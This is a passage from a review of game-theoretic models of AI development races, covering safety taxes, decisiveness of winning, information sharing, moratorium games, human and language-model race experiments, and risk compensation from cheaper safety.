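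| Tax τ (n = 2, e = 1, μ = 1.5) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.6% | 6.5% |

Only in the no-information case does the disaster probability fall to zero once the safety tax τ is below some threshold. With private information there is always some chance that every team is too weak to choose full safety, and with public information there is always some chance of a near tie. When τ is small, halving it cuts the disaster probability to about a quarter with private information and about half with public information. Research that lowers τ has the same effect as raising μ, so policymakers have more influence over μ than Armstrong and colleagues suggested.

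All of this assumes that τ is positive. In comments quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that customers might reward careful firms, and that safety and capability might reinforce each other in systems that work closely with people. In either case τ could be zero or negative.

### Results that depend on the subtraction

The formula subtracts safety linearly, so going from s = 0.9 to s = 1 lowers performance as much as going from 0 to 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who keep this assumption in their own model, call it restrictive. Removing the last few dangers from a system could well be harder than removing the first few. If the formula subtracted τs² instead of τs, full safety would still lower performance by τ, but the final steps would lower it the most. The same balance of gain and loss would then give full safety only up to τ = μ/(2en), half the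 previous threshold.

A given level of safety also subtracts the same absolute amount from strong and weak teams. With public information, two teams with capabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 therefore behave the same as two with 10.2 and 10.5, although full safety subtracts more than either team's entire capability in the first pair and less than a tenth of it in the second. With private information, more capable teams are safer because the reduction is the same for every team, and this pattern disappears if safety takes a share of capability instead.

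Because the top score always wins, two teams that have exactly the same capability and both know it are certain to end in disaster, with Δ = 0 and the leader's safety at zero. This holds even at e = 0.01, where the teams hardly care who wins. At any shared safety level above zero, either team could cut its safety slightly and go from an even chance of winning to a certain win. The 2018 blog post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* calls this jump in the payoff a cliff. A comment on the post attributes the information result to the cliff, because uncertainty about capabilities smooths it out.

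The cliff has much less effect if teams cannot make tiny cuts to safety. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) still subtract safety from capability, but let each of two states choose only between pausing (s = 1) and racing (s = 0.85). They confirm that near-equality is dangerous and that a smaller advantage for the winner reduces the danger. They also find conditions under which both states would pause if each trusted the other to do so, and others under which the leader pauses while the weaker state races.

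The 2013 model already lets a catastrophe be worse than losing whenever e is below 1, although Roussel and colleagues attribute these new outcomes partly to that assumption. If a catastrophe is worth −C and a rival's victory 1 − W, rescaling the payoffs gives an enmity of W/(1 + C), which is low when C is large. The restriction to two safety levels probably matters more for the trust result. In the earlier example of careful and hasty teams, two equal teams with e = 0.4 could both remain careful because the only alternative was a large drop in safety. If they could choose any level, one would lower its safety to 0.999 and win.

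Luck also prevents sudden jumps in the chance of winning, because a tiny cut in safety then raises that chance only slightly. When Emery-Xu and colleagues made the winner uncertain, public information was more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races.

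## Races in which the stronger team can lose, 2018 to 2024

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can win the whole prize. This sudden jump disappears if the team with the lower score sometimes wins. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* therefore gives each developer a probability of winning, because one that puts less into capability might still finish first. Each of the two players divides its resources between safety and capability, and its chance of winning depends on both players' choices.

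### When cutting safety pays

Suppose team 1 wins with probability q and has safety level s₁, while its rival has s₂. With the usual payoffs, team 1 expects

q·s₁ + (1 − q)(1 − e)s₂

Now let the team move a little money from safety to capability. Its chance of winning rises by dq and its safety falls by ds. The extra victories are worth dq·(s₁ − (1 − e)s₂), since each one replaces a possible safe win by the rival. The added danger costs q·ds, because it matters only when the team wins. The move therefore pays if

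(ds/s₁) / (dq/q) < 1 − (1 − e)s₂/s₁

The left side is the percentage loss of safety for each one percent gain in the chance of winning. If both teams are equally safe, the right side is the enmity, e. If a team raises its chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a 2% gain, by lowering its safety from 0.9 to 0.891, a 1% loss, the ratio is 0.5, so the team should make the cut only if its enmity is above about 0.5. At the cliff, a tiny cut in safety doubles the chance of winning from 50% to 100%. The ratio is then practically zero, so the team should make the cut at any positive enmity.

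In some cases, the inequality also implies that racing harder is a mistake. If e = 0.4 and a team with s₁ = 0.5 faces a rival with s₂ = 0.9, the right side is 1 − 0.6 × 1.8 = −0.08. No cut in safety can satisfy the inequality, so the team should move money towards safety. If disaster is so much worse than losing that e is close to zero, a team should cut its safety only when its rival is less safe.

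The same formula applies to a lone developer with a deadline. Missing the deadline takes the place of a rival's win, and because it leaves the world as it is, s₂ = 1. The term 1 − e becomes the value of carrying on as before, relative to the value of a successful AI. If later generations are likely to handle the technology more wisely, that value could exceed 1, and the developer should then work only on safety.

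### A reckless rival

In the post's most surprising example, a team has no enmity (e = 0) and wants only to avoid disaster. Its rival is likely to win and is much less careful. The team starts with a chance of winning q₀ and a safety level s₀, and the rival's safety level is r·s₀, with r below 1. If the team fully copied the rival's allocation, its chance of winning would rise to 1/2 and its safety level would fall to r·s₀. Both change linearly as the team shifts its allocation toward the rival's.

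The post originally concluded that the team should start cutting its safety if s₀ − q₀ is below 1/2. A commenter found that the calculation used one probability in place of another, and the author agreed. The correct condition is q₀ < 1/4.

The team improves on the rival's safety only in the races it wins. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to q, the team's chance of winning, multiplied by its remaining safety advantage over the rival, which is proportional to 1/2 − q. The product q(1/2 − q) is largest at q = 1/4, so a team with a lower q should cut its safety until q reaches 1/4, whatever the value of r.

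Suppose a team with safety s₀ = 0.9 has a q₀ = 0.1 chance of beating a rival with safety 0.3. If the team changes nothing, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36%. If it cuts its safety to 0.675, it wins a quarter of the time and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 39%. Cutting its safety to the rival's level of 0.3 would lower that chance to 30%. The uncorrected condition implies that the team should make no cut.

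These results depend on the straight-line trade-off, and they describe one team's best move when its rival's choice is fixed. Another commenter doubted that a single decision captures the main pressure. The commenter described a race with hundreds of rounds, each bringing a team new money and staff in proportion to its past spending on capability. The inequality leaves out that effect, which would make early caution set a team back more than it appears to in one round.

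### Adding luck to the 2013 model

Emery-Xu and colleagues solved for both sides' choices in a paper that the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in 2023 and in print in 2024. They consider two states racing for a powerful military technology. They keep the set-up of the 2013 model, including p = c − s, but victory now depends on a logistic contest:

q₁ = exp(m·p₁) / (exp(m·p₁) + exp(m·p₂))

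The formula depends only on the gap between the two performances, so it works even when subtracting safety produces a negative score. A lead of 0.1 gives the stronger state a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 62% at m = 5, 73% at m = 10 and 99% at m = 50. These values of m are not comparable with those in the ratio formula. At m = 1, performances of 60 and 40 give the leader a 60% chance of winning under the ratio formula but make its victory almost certain under this one.

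Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret low decisiveness as a search through many ideas for one that works, and high decisiveness as the refinement of a technology that researchers already understand. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra investment would help. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and spending on the Manhattan Project rose sharply.

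Luck changes the outcome most when two teams are close. In the earlier example, the teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, e = 0.4, and each team knows the other's capability. In the 2013 model, the leader chooses s = 0.5 and always wins, so the disaster probability is 50%. With a logistic contest at m = 10, the leader chooses 0.65 and the follower 0.53, and the disaster probability is about 39%. At m = 5, the leader is fully safe, the follower chooses 0.91, and the disaster probability falls to 3%. The leader now loses 36% of the time, but it no longer has to give up half its safety to stay ahead of its rival.

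### What each team knows

If no team knows any capability, both choose the same safety level. A small cut ε then raises a team's chance of winning by ε(F(μ) − F(0))/μ, where F(c) is the chance that a team with capability c beats a random rival that chooses the same safety. The difference F(μ) − F(0) measures how much better the strongest possible team does than the weakest. Setting the gain from extra victories equal to the added danger gives

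s = μ / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)])

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With unlimited decisiveness, the strongest team always wins and the weakest always loses, so the difference is 1 and the formula reduces to the 2013 result, μ/(2e). For e = 1 and μ = 1.5, that is 0.75. At m = 5, the strongest team wins 91% of the time and the weakest 9%. Safety rises to 0.92, and it reaches 1 once m falls below about 3.7.

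Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, with no information or private information, more decisive races are more dangerous, except where the danger is already zero. With public information, their proof covers only the two extremes of decisiveness, and in their simulations the danger falls slightly again beyond m = 20.

In their simulation with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. They argue that close rivals, the main danger under public information, quickly become more careful once small cuts in safety no longer decide the race, whereas teams with private information adjust more slowly. This result would qualify the warning by Armstrong and colleagues about openness, since sharing information about capabilities would be harmful only late in a race or in a mature field.

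However, the formula behind the private-information results appears to be wrong when decisiveness is limited. For a team with capability c, Emery-Xu and colleagues give

s(c) = ∫F(t)^e dt / F(c)^e

where the integral covers all values of t up to c. F is the chance of winning when both teams are equally safe, but under private information stronger teams choose more safety, which makes the gap in performance smaller than the gap in capability. With unlimited decisiveness this is harmless, because only the order of the scores matters. With luck, the size of the gap matters too.

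The private-information formula gives the wrong limit as μ approaches zero. In that limit every team has the same capability, so it cannot matter who knows what, and the three information cases should agree. At e = 1, the no-information and public-information equilibria both correctly approach s = 2/m, but the private-information formula approaches about 1.39/m, which is too low.

The table compares that formula with a direct numerical solution of the same game, for e = 1 and μ = 1.5.

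| Decisiveness m | No information | Private, published formula | Private, solved directly | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 25% | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 8% | 43% | 35% | 44% |
| 3 | 0% | 31% | 18% | 24% |

At m = 3, public information looks safer under the published formula, which puts the danger at 24% with public information and 31% with private information. The direct solution gives 18% for private information, so public information is still more dangerous. The reversal therefore seems to come from the formula, at least when enmity is this high. At lower enmity public information can be safer, but that was already true of some races in the 2013 model. Luck clearly reduces the danger in all three cases.

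### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results about information with four cases. In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles and rushed to build them. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned the Soviet Union had only 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, revealed a close rival and set off the space race. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and provoked no race. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states that could build nuclear weapons accept being well behind the nuclear powers.

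These cases fit the model only loosely. They mostly concern how fast states built weapons, or whether they built any, and include little about each state's precautions. The missile case also involves false information, because Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, whereas states in the model have correct beliefs about the range of possible rivals. The atomic bomb is similarly weak evidence about decisiveness. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the project still went ahead with its first test. By then, however, the war had increased both enmity and certainty about the physics.

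### When the loser's safety also counts

A state can cause a disaster before anyone has won, for instance in a failed test. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by replacing the winner's safety with a weighted average:

γ·s(winner) + (1 − γ)·s(loser)

The weight γ runs from 1, where only the winner matters, down to 0.5, where both states matter equally. With no information, equilibrium safety becomes the earlier formula multiplied by

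γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

again with a maximum of 1. If e = 1 and γ = 0.5, the multiplier is one half. In the example with μ = 1.5 and m = 5, safety falls from 0.92 to 0.46 and the disaster probability rises from 8% to 54%.

All of that increase comes from the states choosing less safety. If both kept their safety at 0.92, the weighted average would also be 0.92 and the danger would stay at 8%. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, by contrast, the risks are independent, so a second risky project adds danger even if nobody changes their behaviour. The states take less care because caution has become a public good. Half of the benefit of a state's precautions now arises in races that its rival wins, and at e = 1 the state places no value on that half.

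Lower enmity weakens the effect because each state still gets something from a rival's safe victory. At e = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.8. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that danger also rises with the loser's influence, under both private and public information. In their public-information simulations, races are especially dangerous when decisiveness is high and the loser is influential, and a race can become almost maximally dangerous while enmity is still low.

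They also let some states mind a disaster more than others, and assume that democracies mind more than autocracies. A state that minds less takes more risks, and its rival responds by taking more risks too. A democracy is therefore less careful against an autocracy than against another democracy. This result requires only that one side minds disaster more than the other, so it would also apply to two companies if one had more to lose.

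### The same tax under different winning rules

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the alignment tax at 1 throughout. With a general tax, p = c − τs, and two teams that know they are equally capable, each team's chance of winning rises by mτε/4 when it cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Victory instead of defeat is worth es, and the cut adds danger in the half of races that the team would have won anyway. Setting mτes/4 equal to 1/2 gives

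s = 2/(mτe)

with full safety if this is 1 or more. For equal teams, halving decisiveness therefore has the same effect as halving the tax. The table gives the disaster probability when e = 1 and only the winner can cause a disaster.

| Tax τ | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 50 | Unlimited m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 60% | 92% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

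A tax of 0.5 is harmless in the first column and makes disaster certain in the last, although the technology is the same in both. Under the 2013 rule, lowering the tax does not make two equal teams safer unless it falls to zero. When luck affects the race, both teams choose full safety once the tax falls below 2/(me).

Nobody has measured m for AI, and teams act on their beliefs about its value. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can itself raise the danger, because a developer that overestimates how much a small lead will help it win has more reason to cut safety.

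## Safety as a choice between slow and fast development, 2019 to 2026

In the 2013 model and its successors, a team can choose any safety level between 0 and 1. In another group of models, each developer chooses between a slow, safe path and a fast, unsafe one, so safety slows development instead of reducing capability. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model of this kind that several later papers extend.

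### Two speeds

In the model, a safe team moves at speed 1 and reaches "AI supremacy" in some field after W rounds of development. It pays a cost k each round for its precautions. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a speed v greater than 1, so it needs only W/v rounds. At v = 1.5, work that takes a safe team 30 months takes an unsafe team 20. The first team to finish wins a prize B, and teams that tie share it. In each round, the teams also divide a smaller benefit b from intermediate products in proportion to their speeds.

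An unsafe team has a disaster with probability p and loses everything it has earned. A safe team faces no such risk, so its safety level is s = 1, while an unsafe team's is s = 1 − p. (Here p is the chance of disaster, not performance, and s is the safety level, although Han and colleagues use s for speed.) In the basic version, a disaster hurts only the team that caused it.

### Imitation instead of calculation

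Han and colleagues predict behaviour with evolutionary game theory, which replaces calculating players with a population that learns by copying. Picture 100 developers, each following a fixed rule and racing the others in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's rule with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

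The constant β measures the strength of imitation. At β = 0 the developer copies another with probability one half, regardless of earnings, and at a high β it almost always copies whoever earns more. Developers also occasionally try a different rule at random. The model predicts the share of time the population spends following each rule.

The three rules are always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. When two rules compete in a large population, the rule that earns more when half the population follows each is more likely to take over. This approach requires no foresight from developers, so it suits markets where firms see what worked for others. It suits a single race for transformative AI much less well, because developers could not watch earlier races finish before choosing.

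### Short races

A race is short if the prize, spread over its rounds, far exceeds the benefit of any one round. In the main example of Han and colleagues, the prize B is 10,000, the number of rounds W is 100, the benefit per round b is 4 and the cost of precautions per round k is 1, so the prize is worth 100 per round. The average payoffs per round, in units of B/W and without the small terms, are as follows.

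| Own choice | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)v | (1 − p)v/2 |

The factor v appears because an unsafe team collects its prize after fewer rounds. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)v/2, which gives

p > 1 − 1/v

Safety spreads through the population if a safe team earns more on average against an even mix of rivals. This requires 1/2 + 0 to be greater than (1 − p)v + (1 − p)v/2, which gives

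p > 1 − 1/(3v)

Between these thresholds, developers would all be better off if everyone developed safely, but imitation spreads unsafe development. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone above it, safe development spreads without intervention. In the innovation zone below it, unsafe development spreads and gives developers higher payoffs than safe development would.

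The same payoffs also give a Nash threshold of p = 1 − 1/(2v). Above it, a safe team facing a safe rival has no reason to switch, because 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)v.

| Speed of unsafe teams, v | Safety is collectively better above | Mutual safety is a Nash equilibrium above | Safety spreads by imitation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
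| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The dilemma zone has a width of 2/(3v), so it is widest when the speed advantage is smallest. At v = 1.1, unsafe teams are only 10% faster, but unsafe development spreads at any disaster probability up to 70% because the faster team takes the whole prize, however narrow its lead. At exactly v = 1, safe and unsafe teams would tie, and safety would spread at any positive risk. The slightest speed advantage raises the risk threshold for safety to spread from zero to about 67%, a jump that also appears in the 2013 model.

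The zone is much smaller if luck affects who wins, so that an unsafe team beats a safe one with probability v/(1 + v) instead of always. At v = 1.1, the unsafe team wins 52% of the time, and safety spreads once p exceeds 0.13 instead of 0.70. At v = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.45.

The money cost of safety hardly matters in a short race because it is so small next to the prize. With the example's numbers and v = 1.5, doubling k from 1 to 2 raises the threshold for collective benefit only from 0.34 to 0.35. Monitoring has similarly little effect. In Han and colleagues' model, an inspector catches an unsafe team with some probability each round, but the team then loses only its income from intermediate products and can still win the prize. Conditional safety doesn't help either, because a conditionally safe developer responds too late to close its rival's lead.

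More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With n teams, the collective threshold stays at 1 − 1/v, but safety spreads only if

p > 1 − 1/(n·Hₙ·v), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

For five teams and v = 1.5, the threshold is 0.94. One unsafe team is enough to keep all the safe teams from winning the prize, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team.

The lower threshold is more questionable than the upper one. It implies that two developers at v = 1.5 should both accept a 30% chance of disaster, because they finish in two thirds of the time and the model counts payoffs per round. That makes sense for firms that can start another race as soon as one ends. If the prize comes only once and its date is unimportant, v drops out of the payoffs. Safety is then better for the developers as a group at any positive risk, but it spreads only above p = 2/3, whatever the speed advantage.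 The comparison also leaves out harm to the public. Han and colleagues do consider disasters that wipe out safe rivals' earnings too, but this changes nothing in a short race, since a safe team that loses to an unsafe one has no prize to lose.

### Long races

If supremacy is a million rounds away, the prize of 10,000 is worth 0.01 per round, so income from intermediate products almost entirely determines the teams' payoffs. With b = 4, k = 1 and v = 1.5, two safe teams earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe teams earn 2 each before accounting for disasters. When a safe team faces an unsafe one, the safe team earns 0.6 and the unsafe team earns 2.4.

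Without monitoring, safety is collectively better when 1 > 2(1 − p), that is, when p is above 0.5. This threshold no longer depends on speed, because two equally fast teams share the market equally. The monetary cost of safety now matters a great deal. Always-safe developers spread only when p is above 0.64, which leaves a dilemma zone between 0.5 and 0.64, like the one in short races.

Monitoring can reverse the dilemma. If an inspector catches each unsafe developer half the time, a developer that is caught loses that round's income and a safe rival gets the whole market. Always-safe developers then spread at any p, even when p is below 0.33 and all developers would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races, such as by monitoring less. This advice again depends on counting only the developers' losses.

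They find a similar reversal without monitoring, because conditionally safe developers spread once p exceeds 0.25. That result looks doubtful, because the payoff formula gives a conditionally safe developer no risk of disaster against an unsafe rival, even though it is unsafe in every round after the first. If it faced the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 0.5, which is also where safety becomes collectively better.

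### Networks of developers

Real developers don't all compete equally with one another. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed always-safe and always-unsafe developers on networks where each races and copies only its neighbours. On a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, the results barely differ from those of a population where everyone competes with everyone. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many links and most developers have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much rarer in the dilemma zone of short races but doesn't disappear. In long races on these networks, unsafe development becomes more common where it has the higher payoff, and occasionally where it doesn't.

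A developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so well-connected developers, or hubs, earn more and their neighbours copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the advantage of scale-free networks nearly vanished. They also forced some developers to be safe permanently, starting with the best connected. In short races, making the hubs safe sharply reduced unsafe behaviour elsewhere. In long races, making only the largest hub safe usually made the whole population safe, even when developers would have earned more by taking risks.

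These results suggest that regulators could concentrate on a few influential firms. But each link in the network is a separate race with its own prize. This fits a firm that competes in many product markets, but not a handful of laboratories pursuing one decisive breakthrough, because they are all in the same race and none of them is a hub.

### Two countries that can accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two governments choosing how fast to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each government either develops AGI at a baseline rate or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk.

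If both countries choose the same option, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to q. G is the difference in value between coming first and coming second. If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected loss d from disasters, and d is no higher if both accelerate.

Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − q, so it pays if

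(0.5 − q)G > d

The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Each country accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept to the baseline rate. If d is larger, the game is a coordination game with two equilibria: both hold back, or both accelerate. For example, suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and q = 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. At d = 1, a country whose rival keeps to the baseline rate gets 7.2 by accelerating and 7 by holding back. At d = 2, it gets only 6.2 by accelerating, so both holding back is an equilibrium.

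Since q cannot be negative, the prisoner's dilemma requires d to be less than half of G. An added 10% risk of a catastrophe ten times as bad as losing first place exceeds this limit. The dispute over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma is therefore largely about the size of the expected harm. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma, partly because they think its defenders overestimate the benefits of racing.

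Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in the RAND game at any d. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm, so the other adds no danger by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might raise the risk. If the increase were large enough, a country could do better by holding back even when its rival accelerates.

Restraint is much easier to sustain in a repeated version of the model. AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. A country that breaks the agreement has an advantage for only one round before its rival responds. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving per round, and the countries' income in the meantime doesn't depend on their choices, restraint is stable once d exceeds 0.12 instead of 1.2. This requires each country to detect acceleration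 within a round, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification. Acceleration in their model affects which country reaches AGI first but not how soon AGI arrives, whereas in the model of Han and colleagues it affects both.

### A moratorium between unequal states

Roussel and colleagues keep the 2013 performance function in their moratorium game, but each state can only pause (s = 1) or race (s = 0.85). They base the 15% risk of disaster from racing on surveys of AI researchers, and argue that a choice between two options is closer to how governments decide. A logistic contest determines the winner, with decisiveness m = 10 in their first example. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if its rival wins safely and −C if there is a disaster.

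Their threshold formulas give the following outcomes for equal states and for a leader whose capability is 0.2 higher.

| Equilibrium | Equal states | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.35 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | never | C from 1.35 to 3.6 |
| Either both pause or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Over a wide range of C, equal states need trust in order to pause, since each would do so only if it expected the other to. A clear lead removes the need for trust. The leader pauses even against a racing rival once C exceeds 1.35, because it still has a good chance of winning and greatly fears a disaster. The follower pauses only above C = 3.6, since racing is its best hope of overtaking.

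A pause is easier to sustain when luck plays a larger role. If m falls from 10 to 5, equal states can both pause in equilibrium once C reaches 0.8, and a pause is the only equilibrium above 2.2. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly perceive C as high, citing opinion polls, expert statements and the new government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it does not measure any government's C on the model's scale.

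### How a free choice can end at an extreme

In some models, developers choose between extremes even though they could choose anything in between. Suppose a developer can run at any speed a from 0 to 1, and its hazard rates of success and disaster are both proportional to a. Let these be 0.2a and 0.05a per year. A careful rival succeeds at a rate of 0.1, and the discount rate is 0.05. If success is worth 1, the rival's success 0.5 and a disaster −d, the developer's expected payoff is

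(0.2a − 0.05ad + 0.05) / (0.25a + 0.15)

The numerator and denominator of this fraction are both linear in a, so the fraction either rises or falls over the whole range of a, and the best speed is 0 or 1. Here the developer goes at full speed if d is below 2.33 and stops if d is above it. At the threshold, all speeds are equally good.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern for firms that can choose any speed. In the paper's restrained equilibrium, two firms that are level with each other race while their systems are within the limits of known safety methods, and either stop or race once beyond those limits. They move at an intermediate pace only at the boundary.

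A linear trade-off between safety and performance is not enough to make teams choose either full safety or none. Teams in the 2013 model often choose partial safety because cutting safety raises their chance of winning but lowers the value of each win. Their expected payoff is the product of the two, which peaks at an intermediate level of safety. All-or-nothing behaviour arises when danger and progress both grow in proportion to speed, so that each added unit of speed adds the same danger.

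### Small cuts that two options leave out

A two-option model can make safety look more stable than it is, as with the careful and hasty teams earlier, and adding luck to the model does not remove the problem. In the moratorium game with equal states and C = 2, each state expects 0.50 if both pause. If one state switched to s = 0.85, its payoff would fall to 0.45, so the pause looks stable when that is the only alternative. But switching to s = 0.95 would raise its payoff to 0.53. If both states could choose any level, they would settle at s = 0.6, with a 40% chance of disaster, compared with at most 15% in the two-option game. With a free choice, equal states would both pause only if C were at least 4, compared with 1.6 when they have two options.

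Roussel and colleagues expect that a third option, continuing with more safety, would be rational in some circumstances. Whether small cuts are possible may depend on the agreement. A ban on something visible, such as training runs above a certain size, comes closer to a choice between two options than a promise to be careful does.

The compliance zone in the short races of Han and colleagues is even more fragile, because it exists only if developers cannot take a small risk. If a developer could be unsafe in any share of its rounds, with risk proportional to that share, a tiny share would be enough to beat a safe rival at almost no risk. Two equal developers would keep raising their shares to overtake each other until both were unsafe in every round, at any p below 1.

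In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people in races where players chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps each round, so they could mix the two. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The winner got 100 points but could lose everything. The probability of this loss was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

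Even when the maximum risk is 90%, always playing safe is a poor strategy against an opponent who does the same. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright at a 10% risk, with an expected score of about 99 points.

Participants made unsafe moves 64% of the time at the lowest maximum risk and 56% of the time at the two higher levels, 60% and 90%. The planned comparison between those two levels found no difference, and a separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent more than doubled the odds that a participant would make one in the next round. The evidence that falling behind encourages risk is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was statistically significant in only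 one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the experiment that uses four fixed rules, two of them conditional. With strong imitation, the model predicts unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels. The participants did not show this sudden switch. The model fits the data best when imitation is very weak and random experimentation is common, so most of the fit comes from noise.

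In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Most of the models repeated a few patterns of play, while the human players together showed all eleven patterns the researchers identified. The shares of unsafe moves are weak evidence of strategic reasoning. When the researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

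## When cheaper safety fails to lower risk, 2021 to 2026

In the models that subtract safety from capability, research that lowers the alignment tax makes races safer or, at worst, leaves them as dangerous as before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a less reassuring scenario, in which safety researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and explain it to every company and government. Several years later, deployed systems are just as risky as before.

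The announcement explains this by risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Developers in a race have a further reason to take more risk, because extra performance helps them beat their rivals.

### The safety-performance tradeoff

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, study this effect with a frontier, the curve of the highest safety a developer can reach at each level of performance. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. Developers can then move along the new curve to a riskier system with higher performance. The breakthrough comes from outside and costs the developers nothing, unlike safety research they fund themselves.

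A straight-line frontier shows how the two movements can cancel out. The formula and numbers here are an illustration, not the web app's own settings. Suppose each point of performance adds κ (kappa) to the probability of disaster:

s = 1 − κp

A safety breakthrough lowers κ, the steepness of the tradeoff. Two equal developers choose p, the ratio formula with decisiveness m gives their chances of winning, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If one developer raises its performance by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/(4p), and each extra victory is worth es. Its safety falls by κε, which matters in the half of races it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

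mes/(4p) = κ/2, which gives κp = me/(2 + me)

The left side of the last equation, κp, is the disaster probability, and the right side does not contain κ. At m = 1 and e = 0.5, the disaster probability is therefore 20% for any steepness κ. If a breakthrough halves κ from 2% to 1% per point, both developers double their performance from 10 to 20 points, and the disaster probability stays at 20%.

### The performance boundary

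Developers can fully offset a safety improvement only if they can keep raising performance. Trager and colleagues also consider a performance boundary, beyond which gains are prohibitively expensive. Developers at the boundary do not respond to a safety improvement by raising performance, so the improvement lowers the danger.

If the boundary in the example is 40 points, the disaster probability is either me/(2 + me) or 40κ, whichever is smaller.

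| Risk per point, κ | Performance at e = 0.5 | Danger at e = 0.1 | Danger at e = 0.5 | Danger at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 4.8% | 20% | 33% |
| 1% | 20 | 4.8% | 20% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 4.8% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.25% | 40 | 4.8% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 4% | 4% | 4% |

At e = 0.5, the first two halvings of κ do not lower the risk, and the third halves it. Developers with e = 1 reach the boundary once κ falls below 0.83%, whereas those with e = 0.1 reach it only below 0.12%. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes from the web app that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because such companies already operate at the boundary. If companies are not yet at the boundary, only the largest improvements are guaranteed to make them safer.

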